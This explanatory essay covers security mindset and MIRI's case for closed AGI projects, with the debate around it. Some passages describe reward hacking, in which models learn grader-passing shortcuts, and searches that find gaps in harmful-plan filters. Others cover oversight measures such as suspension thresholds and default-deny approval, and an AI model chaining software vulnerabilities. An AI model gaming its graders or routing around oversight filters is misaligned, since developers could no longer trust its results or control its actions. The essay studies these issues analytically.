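# Security mindset, secrecy and closure in a safety-focused AGI project

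## Where the idea of a careful, closed AGI project came from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Researchers disagree about exactly which systems would qualify, and Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, instead grade systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, including when it is very capable. Nobody in the 2010s knew how to do this for an AGI, and some of the people who worried most about the problem came to think that much would depend on what kind of organisation built the first AGI.

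In 2017 and 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and then-director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, described an unusually demanding kind of AGI project. Its researchers would distrust their own reasons for thinking their system safe, accept the resulting delay, keep their discoveries from outsiders, and still stay ahead of less careful rivals.

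In a fundraising post of 1 December 2017, MIRI (2017) derived this project by working backwards from a good long-run future. MIRI argued that such a future needs a stable period in which people can work out what they want, and that somebody must first end the danger of a catastrophe caused by AGI. It thought the most likely way to do this was with some technology that an early AGI would help to develop. That AGI would have to be aligned and have only the minimum capabilities needed for the job. The builder would be a "strategically adequate" project, meaning one with strong operational security, research closure, trustworthy command, a commitment to the common good, security mindset, enough resources and a heavy priority on alignment work. Its developers would also have to be able to explain what every part of their system was computing and why. MIRI did not believe that any existing project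 met all these conditions. It accepted that there were other routes to a good outcome but rated them less likely.

### The argument in four steps

Closure is an unusual virtue for a scientific project. The argument for it is that safety work takes extra time, so a careful project needs a lead over careless ones, and it must be closed because leaks would destroy that lead.

Yudkowsky argued for the first step in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a fictional dialogue between Coral, a computer security professional, and Amber, who has invested in a startup that builds trading drones. Amber hopes to make the drones secure in a couple of hurried weeks. Coral answers that a careful version of a novel system will take at least two years or 50% longer than a careless one, whichever is less, even if both teams have the same tools, insights, people and resources. Coral calls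 this a very optimistic lower bound. The figure is a fictional character's rule of thumb and isn't based on measurements.

Taken at face value, though, it suggests how large a lead the second step requires. If the careless rival needs two years, the careful project needs three, and must be at least one year ahead to finish first. If the rival needs six years, the careful project needs eight. A safe lead is one long enough for the careful project to complete its safety work before a careless one catches up. Coral suggests getting one by having far more resources than the competitor, "or some other kind of very major advantage", and finds the whole situation nightmarish.

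The third step follows from something else Coral tells Amber: if a method lets one team be careful quickly, another team can use the same method without the care and go faster still. So when a careful project's discoveries reach a rival, the rival can use them to speed up and skip the checks. Copying is also much quicker than discovering. A loose remark about which approach worked might save a competitor months of failed attempts, and anyone who steals a copy of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, has the model itself.

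Closure is then the conclusion. MIRI's fundraising post mentioned closure and the need for a lead side by side but didn't explain the connection, so readers in 2017 had to work out the third step themselves.

The argument is valid, but it depends on conditions that may not hold. If alignment adds only a few weeks to development, almost any lead is long enough. If the leading developers can agree to slow down together, or a government can make them, none of them needs a lead in order to be careful. A lead that is mostly in computing power will survive a leak of ideas better than a lead in the ideas themselves. Closure also slows a project down, because it gives up help and criticism from outside. Closure preserves more of the lead than openness only if leaks would have shortened the lead by more than the loss of outside help does. The four steps alone cannot settle whether that is true, because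 it depends on the size of each effect.

### Four practices under one name

When people call a project of this sort "secure" or "closed", they often conflate four practices with different purposes and drawbacks.

Adversarial engineering means designing a system as if something were searching for its weak points, and removing assumptions on which its safety depends. It concerns how developers build the system and implies nothing about who may look at it. Coral's favourite example, in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* and again in the later dialogue, is OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system whose source code anyone can read.

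Research closure is a project's ability to keep its ideas, code and results inside a trusted group. It usually fails through the project's own people, who change jobs, talk to friends at other laboratories and give tours to visitors. Operational security, or opsec, uses measures such as guarded machines and access checks to stop outsiders and spies from taking what the project keeps closed. Not publishing is only a decision to withhold papers, blog posts and code releases.

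A project can adopt any one of these without the others. A startup in stealth mode publishes nothing, but a competent foreign intelligence service could probably steal its secrets easily. A company can describe its training methods in full and guard its model weights closely, which is opsec with very little closure. A group with excellent closure can still publish whatever it decides to release. Secrecy is also possible without good engineering. The head of Amber's drone company, who already worries about competitors reaching the market first, could protect every trade secret and still ship drones that give money to anyone who fools them.

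The separation matters for weighing evidence. OpenBSD's record supports adversarial engineering but not secrecy; if anything, it is evidence against secrecy. Likewise, a finding that secrecy slows research would not weaken the case for adversarial engineering. The four-step argument needs both closure and opsec, since a project can lose its lead through an employee's talk just as surely as through theft. It does not need a blanket rule against publishing. The project could freely publish results that help other developers make their systems safe without helping them build faster, if it could tell in advance which results those were.

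### From 2008 to 2018

Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and writer on security, brought the phrase "security mindset" to a wide public in March 2008. In *The Security Mindset*, he recalled opening a toy ant farm with a friend and finding a card to send to the company with an address for delivering the ants. His friend was surprised that ants came by mail, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to anyone he named. He wrote that good engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. He doubted that this way of thinking was easy to teach, but he praised a University of Washington course that was trying to teach it. Students in the course posted security reviews on a blog, and one had noticed that a car dealership returned her car after a service when she gave only her last name. The essay does not discuss AI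 or recommend secrecy.

On 11 December 2015, a group of researchers and investors launched OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, with funders who had committed $1 billion. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish, to share any patents with the world and to collaborate freely with other institutions. It also argued that when human-level AI came within reach, it would be important to have a leading research institution that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. So OpenAI started from a premise close to MIRI's, that it matters who is in front, but chose the opposite policy, openness. At least at first, the statement limited this openness on safety grounds. The version that Conn (2015) posted for the Future of Life Institute on the same day, in *OpenAI Announced*, says AI should be spread as widely "as is possible safely".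 The text on OpenAI's own site no longer includes the word "safely".

In 2017 MIRI began to explore new lines of research that involved writing software, citing a changed view of the strategic situation. Since 2014 it had worked mainly on "agent foundations", the mathematics of how an idealised reasoner should think and decide, and had published the results. It hoped to hire about ten research staff over two years. It spent about $1.9 million in 2017 and could not outspend the large AI laboratories. It planned to pass its insights on to leading or rising developers, and did not present itself as the future builder of AGI. It said it was on good terms with most of these developers.

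The two dialogues appeared in the same period. In the first, Yudkowsky adopted Schneier's term, split the skill into an easier and a harder half, and applied the harder half to AGI. MIRI posted the second on 26 November 2017, the same month Yudkowsky wrote a private memo on what an adequate AGI project would need. The public had only the one-sentence list in the fundraising post, where MIRI promised to say more about the criteria. Yudkowsky released the memo four and a half years later, on 30 May 2022, as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). In the discussion below it, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that the staff had long wanted to publish the memo but had never managed a revision they were happy with. When he quoted the 2017 strategy there, "strategically adequate" had become "operationally adequate", the memo's term, which suggests that the public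 list and the private memo describe the same project.

The last step came on 22 November 2018, when MIRI announced that most of its results would stay internal unless somebody decided to release them. The policy covered a research institute that was not building an AGI, and several of the reasons for it had nothing to do with rivals, so MIRI had not quite become the closed project described in the memo. But the two ideas overlapped. In MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), Soares wrote of holding back early insights until they were clearer, or until a project with an adequate security mindset and a commitment to the common good asked for them.

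### The opposing view

Many alignment researchers at the time did not accept the first of the four steps. They thought AI systems built with ordinary machine learning could be made safe without much sacrifice, through open work in which people found and fixed problems as they went.

Paul Christiano, then on OpenAI's safety team, was the most prominent of them. *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (Bergal, 2019), written for AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, lists his disagreements with MIRI. One was that Christiano wanted aligned AI systems that are competitive with unaligned ones, meaning roughly that they do the same work about as well and as cheaply, while MIRI was aiming for a single, narrow aligned system that would not destroy the world. Christiano's goal makes most sense if careless rivals are a serious concern, because if caution puts developers at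 a large disadvantage, a few who skip it may overtake all the rest. Yudkowsky's remedy is to get the careful project far enough ahead to withstand that disadvantage. Christiano's is to reduce the disadvantage, and if that works, a careful developer needs no safe lead and has good reason to share the method with competitors rather than keep it secret.

People disagreed about whether this approach could work with ordinary machine learning. MIRI expected that an AGI built on principles like those used in 2018 would be too opaque to align in practice, and was looking for entirely new foundations.

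Other researchers put more weight on time and feedback. *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* (Bergal 2019) reports that Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave a 90% chance that AI systems would be safe without additional intervention. Shah expected capabilities to grow gradually, so that AI systems would fail in small ways before they could fail in ways that kill everyone, and researchers would learn from the small failures. Openness would help them do so, because a laboratory can hardly learn from a failure that another laboratory has hidden.

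Bergal (2020), in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, traced much of the disagreement to two expectations on MIRI's side. The first was that human-level AI would arrive fast, perhaps in a sudden jump. The second was that developers who found a problem would have incentives to patch over the symptom and redeploy. Adam Gleave, one of the relatively optimistic researchers in the same series, partly agreed with the second. He thought the field cared more about flashy results than about reliable systems, and would probably continue to until strong outside or commercial pressure changed it.

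These interviews are better evidence of what the optimists believed than of how common their view was, because AI Impacts had sought out optimists and the summary covers five people. Much of their reasoning relied on guesses about how researchers and institutions would behave and was not very technical. Bergal thought economists or sociologists might be better placed to judge those guesses. Several of the five also felt they did not fully understand the position they were arguing against. Shah believed MIRI still expected a fast takeoff but had no clear picture of why, and he supposed that hearing the reasons would move him somewhat towards MIRI's view.

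## How security mindset differs from ordinary paranoia

Whether careful work takes longer depends on what it involves, which Yudkowsky describes in MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. In this dialogue, a philanthropist named Amber asks Coral why security needs special methods when programmers already try to stop their programs from misbehaving. Coral answers that security takes two skills. Ordinary paranoia means imagining attacks, including weird and clever ones, and blocking each one. Security mindset includes ordinary paranoia and adds a habit of distrusting one's own assumptions and redesigning the system so that its safety no longer depends on them. Coral thinks the second skill is much rarer, and that people who have only the first tend to overestimate how safe they are.

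### Why a search finds what chance never would

Coral begins with the example of a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. That is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of these make the program do something its designer didn't intend, such inputs far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, but they are still only one in 10²³⁰⁰ of all possible inputs.

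If a tester had fed the program a billion random inputs every second for the age of the universe, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds, the test would have covered about 4 × 10²⁶ inputs. The expected number of bad inputs among them is 4 × 10²⁶ divided by 10²³⁰⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻²²⁷⁴, so random testing would almost certainly never reveal the fault.

An attacker who understands a program can read its code, work out what would make it fail, and build an input that does so, instead of trying inputs at random. How long this takes depends on how hard the reasoning is, and hardly at all on how rare such inputs are.

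*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a real flaw of this kind in FFmpeg, a software library that many services use to process video. FFmpeg keeps a table recording which "slice" of a frame each small block of the picture belongs to. The entries go up to 65,535, but that number also marks a block with no slice. Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so the clash made no difference to them. If somebody builds a frame with 65,536 slices, the decoder confuses the two meanings and writes outside its memory. Engineers had tested FFmpeg heavily with fuzzers, programs that feed in millions of randomly generated files and watch for crashes, but these had missed the flaw since 2010. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, found it with an AI model that read the code and tested its guesses about where the bugs were.

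In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Amber concludes that security is hard because the programmer is up against somebody who may be more intelligent. Coral calls this almost right, but says the difficulty comes from optimisation, meaning any process that systematically pushes a system towards particular outcomes. If a program has bad inputs, a strong enough search may find them even if nobody means harm, whereas an attacker's intelligence is no help if there are none to find. Yudkowsky wanted to apply this point to AI, where the search would happen inside the system itself, though whether the analogy holds is a separate question.

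### The password file

A login system must check whether a user has typed the right password. The simplest design keeps all the passwords in a file. An ordinary paranoid imagines a thief reading the file, so moves it to a special part of the disk behind special code. Coral objects that the design still depends on nobody being able to read the file. Code that runs rarely is more likely to contain bugs, and there may be a way to read the disk without going through the special code.

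Amber suggests encrypting the file. But the computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so it must keep the key somewhere, and a thief might steal that too. Amber still counts encryption as progress, since the thief now has to steal two things. Coral asks why she wouldn't then encrypt the key, hide the second key somewhere else, and carry on until there are seven. Amber feels that this is silly but can't say why.

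It is silly because the keys don't fail independently. To see this with some invented numbers, suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding any one hidden key. If the seven searches were independent, the chance of finding all seven would be 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that the attacker knows a way to read the whole disk, hiding places included. The chance of getting everything is then

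0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1⁷ ≈ 1.00001%

which is a hundred thousand times higher than the first figure. An attacker who already has six keys almost certainly got them by reading the disk, so the chance of that attacker also having the seventh is about 99.99%, and not 10%.

Extra keys can even do harm, because each hiding place needs its own code. Coral points out that the code written to hide the fourth key may contain the bug that exposes the disk. The last column of the table shows the result if every hiding place brings a 0.5% chance of such a bug.

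| Hidden keys | All failures independent | Fixed 1% chance of reading the whole disk | Each hiding place adds a 0.5% chance of exposing the disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 10.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 1.0% | 3.4% |

On these numbers a second key helps a lot and a third helps a little, but seven keys are worse than two.

Coral's solution is to store no passwords. The computer stores only the result of putting each password through a one-way hash, a function that is easy to calculate and, as far as anyone knows, impractical to reverse. When somebody logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the two results. A thief who reads the file gets a string that the login system won't accept as a password. Amber sees this as a cleverer trick of the same kind as hiding the keys. Coral replies that in all of Amber's designs the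 computer could still reconstruct the password, so an attacker might be able to trick it into doing so. With hashing it can't, so the argument that the system is secure no longer depends on how well the file is hidden.

Some assumptions remain. A thief with the file can guess passwords at leisure, hash each guess and look for a match. Coral would therefore also "salt" the hash by mixing in a random value that differs from user to user, so that the thief can't prepare one table of hashes for common passwords and look everybody up in it. Salting does little for a user whose password is easy to guess. Coral would still stop outsiders from reading the file, in case the hash function has a secret weakness and because nobody needs to read it. Hiding the file, which was the ordinary paranoid's whole plan, is now a second line of defence.

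The password also passes through the computer's memory at every login. A former security consultant, commenting on MIRI's dialogue, called the standard method horrible partly for this reason. Cryptographers have designed protocols that let users prove they know the password without sending it, so it never enters the server's memory. The consultant thought few websites used these protocols because browser makers and web developers couldn't agree on one. If that is right, getting people to adopt a way of removing an assumption can be harder than finding one.

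### Writing down the safety-story

Coral says the deeper skill is seeing that a system's security rests on a story about why it is safe. This safety-story is a chain of factual assumptions, and Coral wants it to be short and solid. Coral suggests writing the story down, checking that it includes every factual assumption, and then asking whether you believe each one, but introduces this as a "screwy piece of advice that's probably not going to work."

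Amber's first attempt is "The login system works to keep out attackers". Coral rejects it because it only restates the hope that the system works. Amber then says that the password is "too hard" to guess, or has "enough" entropy (a measure, in bits, of how unpredictable it is). Coral rejects these too, because what counts as enough depends on what the designer wants, and the statements should describe the world without mentioning anybody's goals. Coral instead states that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker makes more than a trillion guesses. The second statement breaks down into three more: the system rejects guesses less than one second apart, the attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once.

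A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so 300,000 connections, each making one guess per second, allow about 780 billion guesses a month. Fifty bits means about 1.1 quadrillion equally likely passwords, so even a trillion guesses would have less than a one in a thousand chance of finding a given one.

Writing it out also shows that the limit of a trillion only applies to guesses made through the login page, which Coral doesn't mention. A thief with the file of hashes can guess as fast as the hardware allows. The former consultant's rule of thumb was that 30 bits will often do against an attacker at the login page, but that once somebody steals the file, passwords below 45 bits are lost and anyone below 80 should feel uncomfortable. At 50 bits, Coral's story still depends on nobody reading the file, an assumption that hashing was supposed to remove.

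Having fewer assumptions is better partly because small chances of error add up. If a story depends on ten independent assumptions and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. But Coral adds that the number of assumptions isn't all that matters, since two true ones are better than a single false one.

Amber asks whether more lines of defence would also help. They can, if any one of them is enough to keep the system safe, and Coral supports fallbacks that don't make the system harder to understand or easier to attack. But Coral first wants one main defence that should simply work. Someone who knows no cryptography might invent twenty codes and apply them one after another, trusting that at least one will hold, but Coral expects an intern at the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, to break them all in an afternoon.

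Redundancy helps more when the parts fail independently. Another commenter on MIRI's dialogue brought up Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a key into shares for different trustees so that rebuilding it requires a certain number of shares. Seven shares held by seven people in seven places fail much more independently than seven keys on one disk. The commenter considered this the deep kind of redundancy, and the probability calculation supports that view.

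The Anthropic researchers' work on Linux is a more recent test of layered defences, and it gives Coral mixed support. Carlini and colleagues reported in April 2026 that their model had found a number of flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely. After several thousand scans, it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack, because other layers of defence stopped it. The layers did worse against users who already had an account on the machine. In nearly a dozen cases, the model took full control by chaining two, three or four flaws together. The researchers concluded that measures which only make an attack tedious may become much weaker against AI, while hard barriers stay useful. Their own examples make that distinction a little less clear, because they count the random placement of the kernel in memory as a hard barrier but describe attacks that got past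 it by using a second flaw to locate the kernel.

### Harmless failures

Yudkowsky took his best everyday example from the computer scientist Ed Felten. In *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Felten wrote about companies that send customers email they don't want answered. Many put donotreply@donotreply.com in the "From" line, although somebody else owned that domain. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ain't Nobody's Business But My Own* (2008) identifies the owner as Chet Faliszek, who bought it in 2000 as a lark. He received people's replies to Capital One and Merrill Lynch, and network diagrams and data on security weaknesses from Yardville National Bank. Felten added that misaddressed messages also bounced to the domain, some containing bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq.

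The senders presumably thought a reply to a false address was a harmless failure. Felten saw two ways to avoid the trouble. One is to think hard about what might arrive at that address and realise that some of it is dangerous. The other is to notice that something is going where it shouldn't and stop it without working out the consequences. The first way works for clever people, but Felten said the second always works.

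"Always" is too strong, but Coral adopts the principle and lists ways to apply it without guessing whether a stranger will register a domain: sending from an address the company controls, keeping the original text out of bounced mail, and not putting anything secret in an unencrypted email.

Small failures can also combine, as in a bug that Carlini and colleagues found in OpenBSD, the operating system that Coral admires. When another computer reported which bytes of a message had arrived, OpenBSD checked the end of the reported range but not the start, which was normally harmless. A second flaw could crash the machine, but only if the start of the range was both below one position and above a later one, which seems impossible. However, the missing check let an attacker choose a start about two billion away from the real range. The subtraction used to compare positions then overflowed, and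 both comparisons came out true. The code dated from 1998. The thousand runs in which the model found this bug and several dozen others cost less than $20,000 in total.

In Coral's example, an ordinary paranoid who sees an input crash the system says that a crash is not as bad as a theft, and waits for somebody to show that the bug can be used to steal data. Somebody with security mindset reasons that this part of the system was never supposed to crash, so their beliefs about the code are false and they don't know what else the code might do. Coral says this is why OpenBSD treats any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole.

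The OpenBSD project tries to fix bugs without first deciding how bad they are. Its security page describes a team of six to twelve people who have been going through the system file by file since 1996, looking for basic software bugs more than for security holes. *Code Audited for Errors*, a slide from the project, says developers should fix a bug and move on because it isn't worth deciding whether the bug is exploitable. The slide credits this approach with finding thousands of errors, often months or years before anyone else reported them.

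But the OpenBSD project doesn't call every crash a security hole. In February 2007, Core Security reported that a malformed network packet could remotely crash the system. The timeline in Core's *OpenBSD's IPv6 mbufs Remote Kernel Buffer Overflow* (2007) shows that the developers had a fix in their main code within six days. They told Core that they no longer used "vulnerability" for bugs that only let someone crash a machine remotely. They also said it would be surprising if anyone could run code through this one, but Core did so on 5 March. The project still published the patch as a "reliability fix" on 7 March and relabelled it a "security fix" two days later. CERT/CC's *OpenBSD IPv6 kernel buffer overflow vulnerability* (2007) confirms that the flaw allowed an attacker to run arbitrary code.

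The episode supports Coral's reasoning better than it supports Coral's description of OpenBSD. Skilled people judged that a bug could do nothing worse than cause a crash, and were proved wrong within a week. They had fixed the bug anyway, so their misjudgement did little damage to the code, but a user deciding how urgently to install the patch would have relied on the label.

The labelling hasn't changed much. heise online's *OpenBSD 7.9* (2026) notes that the project issued its patch for the 1998 bug as a reliability fix. OpenBSD's patch list for November 2026 gives the same label to a set of memory errors that let an unauthenticated stranger crash isakmpd, a program that sets up encrypted connections. A month earlier, though, the developers had removed features from isakmpd to restrict what it may do and so contain the effects of their own mistakes, including bugs that nobody had discovered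 yet.

Some specialists think OpenBSD falls short of this standard elsewhere. *Development practises*, on isopenbsdsecu.re, complains that many of OpenBSD's home-made defences target particular attack techniques, when a good defence should eliminate a whole class of bugs. Coral would presumably agree that a good defence should do this.

### Two examples from AI

Yudkowsky interrupts the dialogue to apply the idea to AGI. He recalls discussing how to measure an AI system's rate of improvement, so that it wouldn't do too much thinking without people involved if it had a breakthrough overnight. The other person thought an AGI was unlikely to gain power so fast. Yudkowsky replied that it shouldn't be anyone's job to guess, and that if a certain speed of improvement would make the system hurt its developers, they have written the wrong code.

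Yudkowsky's alternative is to measure the improvement and suspend the system whenever the improvement exceeds a threshold, until a programmer has checked what happened. If this works, it works whether the improvement takes a year or a millisecond, so the argument that the system is safe no longer depends on a forecast of how fast AI will progress. It depends instead on the measurement detecting the dangerous kinds of improvement, the threshold being sensible, and the suspension taking effect in time. He concedes that the system might fail through some other mistake, but thinks this is better than a system that is dangerous even when it works as designed.

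The second example concerns what the system may do. One approach is to forbid a list of dangerous capabilities and have an operator watch, ready to press a button. This assumes that the list is complete and that the operator is awake and can react in time to prevent a disaster. Yudkowsky would instead let the system use only the capabilities that an operator has approved, and have it wait when it discovers a new one. An inattentive operator then causes only a delay. Security engineers call this principle "default deny". It still depends heavily on the operator, who has to understand a new capability well enough to judge it.

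Yudkowsky doesn't want to rely on barriers around a system that might do harm. If an AGI would hurt people on gaining unlimited power, he argues, its developers have built something that is in a sense already trying to hurt them and failing only for lack of ability. They should build a system that never searches for harmful plans, rather than try to ensure that the search finds none. Hashing plays the same role in the password example, but it was already a known method. When Yudkowsky tries to write the corresponding safety-story for a neural network, he gets only as far as saying that training will reach only settings with certain properties "P", and that no network with those properties will work out how to kill the programmer. He admits that this statement is still too full of goals, and it doesn't specify what P is.

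### Two skills or one scale

Amber says the difference sounds like a matter of degree, with some ideas cleverer than others. Coral grants that real categories are fuzzy but guesses that two kinds of thinking are at work, and cites password rules as evidence. One person imagined an attacker guessing "rainbow" and made users type "rA1nbow!" instead. Another thought of measuring how unpredictable a password is, which would also allow a long string of ordinary words. Hiding the password on the screen is another defence against one imagined attack, a person reading over the user's shoulder. But users who can't see what they are typing may type the password into the browser's address bar and copy it across, which can send it to a search company.

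A commenter on MIRI's dialogue who had recently taken a computer security class argued that the bad password rule can be explained without any missing talent, because a check for capitals and digits is easier to program than a measure of entropy and programmers usually aim to finish the feature. The commenter added that exam scores in the class had formed a single hump, whereas one would expect two if people either had the ability or lacked it. The exam is weak evidence, though Coral's side has no data at all. Scores that add up many topics tend to form one hump even if a rare talent decides a few of the questions, and it may be that nobody in the class had the talent.

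Others doubt that security people think differently from good engineers. One reader of Schneier's essay objected that good engineering already requires thinking about failures, intended or not. Under CITP's post, a reader called Richard argued that anyone who works on systems with many things happening at once learns that chance, over a few billion events, produces failures more devious than any human opponent could devise. Coral's numbers show a limit to this argument, because a few billion events will reliably turn up a fault that occurs once in a billion but never one that occurs once in 10²³⁰⁰, which an attacker might find. However, Richard also said that he models accidental failures as if they were deliberate attacks, and an engineer who does that has learned security mindset, whether or not they call it that.

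The donotreply.com case doesn't separate the skills cleanly either. One reader of the dialogue thought the danger was straightforward and that missing it was a failure of ordinary paranoia. Coral half agrees, saying an ordinary paranoid might well think of somebody registering the domain, but would then set it aside as unlikely and turn to more urgent worries.

Yudkowsky's distinction between blocking an attack and making its success irrelevant is solid. Anyone can tell which a design does by checking whether the argument for its safety still assumes the attack will fail. His claim that the second kind of idea comes from a distinct and partly innate talent has weaker support, since it rests on Coral's impressions and a remark by Schneier.

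### Whether people can learn it

Schneier had doubts about teaching a security mindset, but he ended his essay by saying that anyone can exercise it by looking at the world from an attacker's point of view. He was writing mostly about what Yudkowsky calls ordinary paranoia, and Coral agrees that training helps with that. For example, one professor set a test that asked for the first 100 digits of pi, so that students had to find a way to cheat. Coral suggests only one exercise for the deeper skill, writing down the safety-story, and is "wildly guessing" that it might help.

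The college course unit *The Security Mindset and Threat Modeling* includes "harmless failure" among the terms students learn, alongside "threat" and "risk". The University of Washington students whom Schneier praised reviewed the security of traffic lights, smart pill boxes and safe deposit boxes. Their reviews show that undergraduates can do the exercise, but not how well the same students would have done before the course. Neither Schneier nor Coral nor the commenter who took the security class cites a study that measured this.

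That commenter worried that Yudkowsky's talk of innate talent would discourage people, and recommended collecting general principles, such as default deny and giving each program the least power it needs, with a real example of each. Coral dismisses such principles as platitudes, but also tells ordinary paranoids to learn the deep solutions that already exist and to ask a professional to check their reasoning. Any competent programmer can hash a password file today because someone else already had the idea. The talent, if it is one, matters most for problems with no standard solution to copy, and in 2017 almost no part of aligning an AGI had one.

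Coral does see something like a gap below ordinary paranoia. "Happy innocents" can't take an attacker's view even when asked. A typical one invents a cipher that combines the data with repeated copies of a short password, and the result is very easy to break. When asked what could go wrong, the inventor says the encryption is so strong that if somebody loses the password, the data will be gone forever. Experts tell amateurs to have their designs reviewed partly for the sake of people like this.

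### When lax security makes sense

Weak security often has nothing to do with a lack of talent and can be a reasonable choice. The student who got her car back from a dealership by giving her last name asked whether it made sense for the dealership to be so lax, and Schneier wondered what its insurance would cover. Checking everyone's identity takes time and annoys customers, so if thefts are rare and the insurer pays, the dealership may have chosen well. One of Schneier's readers admitted to not always locking a car that had no roof or windows in the summer, and to locking up only the front of the radio. The college course also teaches that perfect security doesn't exist and that the subject is about weighing risks.

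The commenter from the security class had seen less defensible cases at work. One employer hired expensive consultants after a large data breach, then didn't take a basic step that would have prevented a repeat. At another, which had a security team, an engineer used the ordinary print function on a web page instead of the safe one, which let an attack through. Searching the code for that function would have caught the mistake. Nobody gets promoted for preventing an attack. If these firms are typical, most software would gain more from consistently applying a little ordinary paranoia than from anything deeper.

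Amber makes a version of this argument, saying that people can't always have everything they want. Coral replies that Amber is trying to negotiate with Murphy's Law, which is impossible. Coral claims only that if you want a complex system to withstand capable attackers, it needs people who think this way, and even they sometimes fail. Owners who don't mind attackers using their light bulbs against other targets, such as a mattress store in Estonia, don't have to secure the bulbs.

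The economic objection and Coral's position are compatible as long as losses are small and somebody can cover them, as when the dealership buys another car. Yudkowsky was thinking of a failure that would kill everyone, and even a small chance of that justifies a lot of expense. But he still needs a way to set priorities. When Amber suggests that users who choose "password" as their password are a likelier danger than an exotic memory bug, Coral says that you have to guard against both. That doesn't help a team decide which assumptions to leave in when it can't remove them all before its deadline.

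## Whether aligning an AI resembles securing a computer

Yudkowsky's advice about AI comes from computer security, where attackers look for flaws. Nobody attacks a neural network while its developers train it, so the comparison holds only if something else finds rare flaws about as reliably as an attacker would. Yudkowsky suggests that optimisation does this.

### Search without an attacker

Developers use reinforcement learning for much of the training of current models. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a set of automatic tests. Any of these will sometimes give high marks to work the developers didn't want, such as code that passes the tests without solving the problem. When a model earns a high score this way,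 researchers call it reward hacking, or taking a shortcut.

Some invented numbers show how much a small flaw in the grader can matter. Suppose that 1% of the solutions a model might produce are shortcuts, and that the grader scores them above every honest solution. A developer who inspects one solution at random has a 1% chance of seeing a shortcut. But suppose training works by drawing n solutions and reinforcing the one with the highest score. It then reinforces a shortcut whenever the batch contains at least one, and the chance of that is

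1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is about 10% for a batch of ten, 63% for a hundred and 99.996% for a thousand. Each time it happens, shortcuts become more common in the next batch. Real training methods are less crude, but they select for score in the same way. Nobody in the example wants the grader to fail, and a developer who had looked at a few random solutions beforehand would probably have thought it reliable.

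Another search may happen inside the finished model. A capable system with a goal compares possible plans and picks the one it predicts will work best. If the goal differs slightly from what the developers meant, that plan may be one they never considered. Yudkowsky's rule in MIRI's first dialogue is therefore not to build an AGI that searches for harmful plans at all. A filter that blocks such plans doesn't stop the search, which can then find any gap in the filter.

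Coral calls a defence "shallow" if it stops only one imagined attack, and prefers deep, general defences, which hold even against attacks nobody foresaw. Coral's example of a shallow defender is Mad-Eye Moody, the wizard in the Harry Potter books who keeps a room full of devices for detecting dark magic but still ends up locked in a trunk while somebody impersonates him.

Yudkowsky's rule describes the system developers should want, but not how to build it. The rule is hard to follow because useful planning turns up harmful plans alongside good ones. For example, a search for ways to cut a hospital's costs will find some that hurt patients. Also, no one can yet look inside a large neural network and reliably tell which searches it is running.

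Yudkowsky and Soares restated the comparison in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect aligning a superintelligence, an AI that far outdoes people at nearly everything, to combine the difficulties of space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Engineers can't repair a probe after launch, a reactor can go out of control faster than its operators can react, and a secure system has to withstand the unusual cases that attackers look for.

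Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that the book offers vague theory, parables and analogies in place of evidence. They have a stake in this, since by their own account their critics say their work will destroy the world. But they are right that analogies can't replace evidence. An analogy with security can suggest where to look for a failure, and someone still has to check whether the failure is there.

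People on Yudkowsky's side have also pointed out a gap in the argument. In one forum discussion, a participant who shared his worries said that security mindset doesn't show that AI is dangerous, any more than it shows that hackers can read passwords out of your head. The case for danger rests on other arguments: that people can't state exactly what they want, that some subgoals, such as gaining resources, help with almost any goal, and that a system may understand human wishes without caring about them. If those arguments are wrong, there is little reason to expect an AI's search to find plans that hurt anyone.

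### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, thinks security is the wrong field for alignment to borrow from. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), he argues that a defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. A training technique that gives an AI good values 99% of the time would keep that success rate, because gradient descent doesn't change its own workings to defeat the technique. Pope considers such a technique very close to a full solution.

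How good that is depends on what the 99% refers to. If 99 out of 100 training runs produce an AI with good values, and developers only do a few such runs, Pope's conclusion follows. If it means that one AI behaves well in 99% of situations, the AI will misbehave 10,000 times in a million, and could do so far more often if something steers it towards the bad 1%. In the batch example above, selection without any adaptation was enough to make a grader that was wrong about only 1% of solutions reinforce shortcuts nearly every time.

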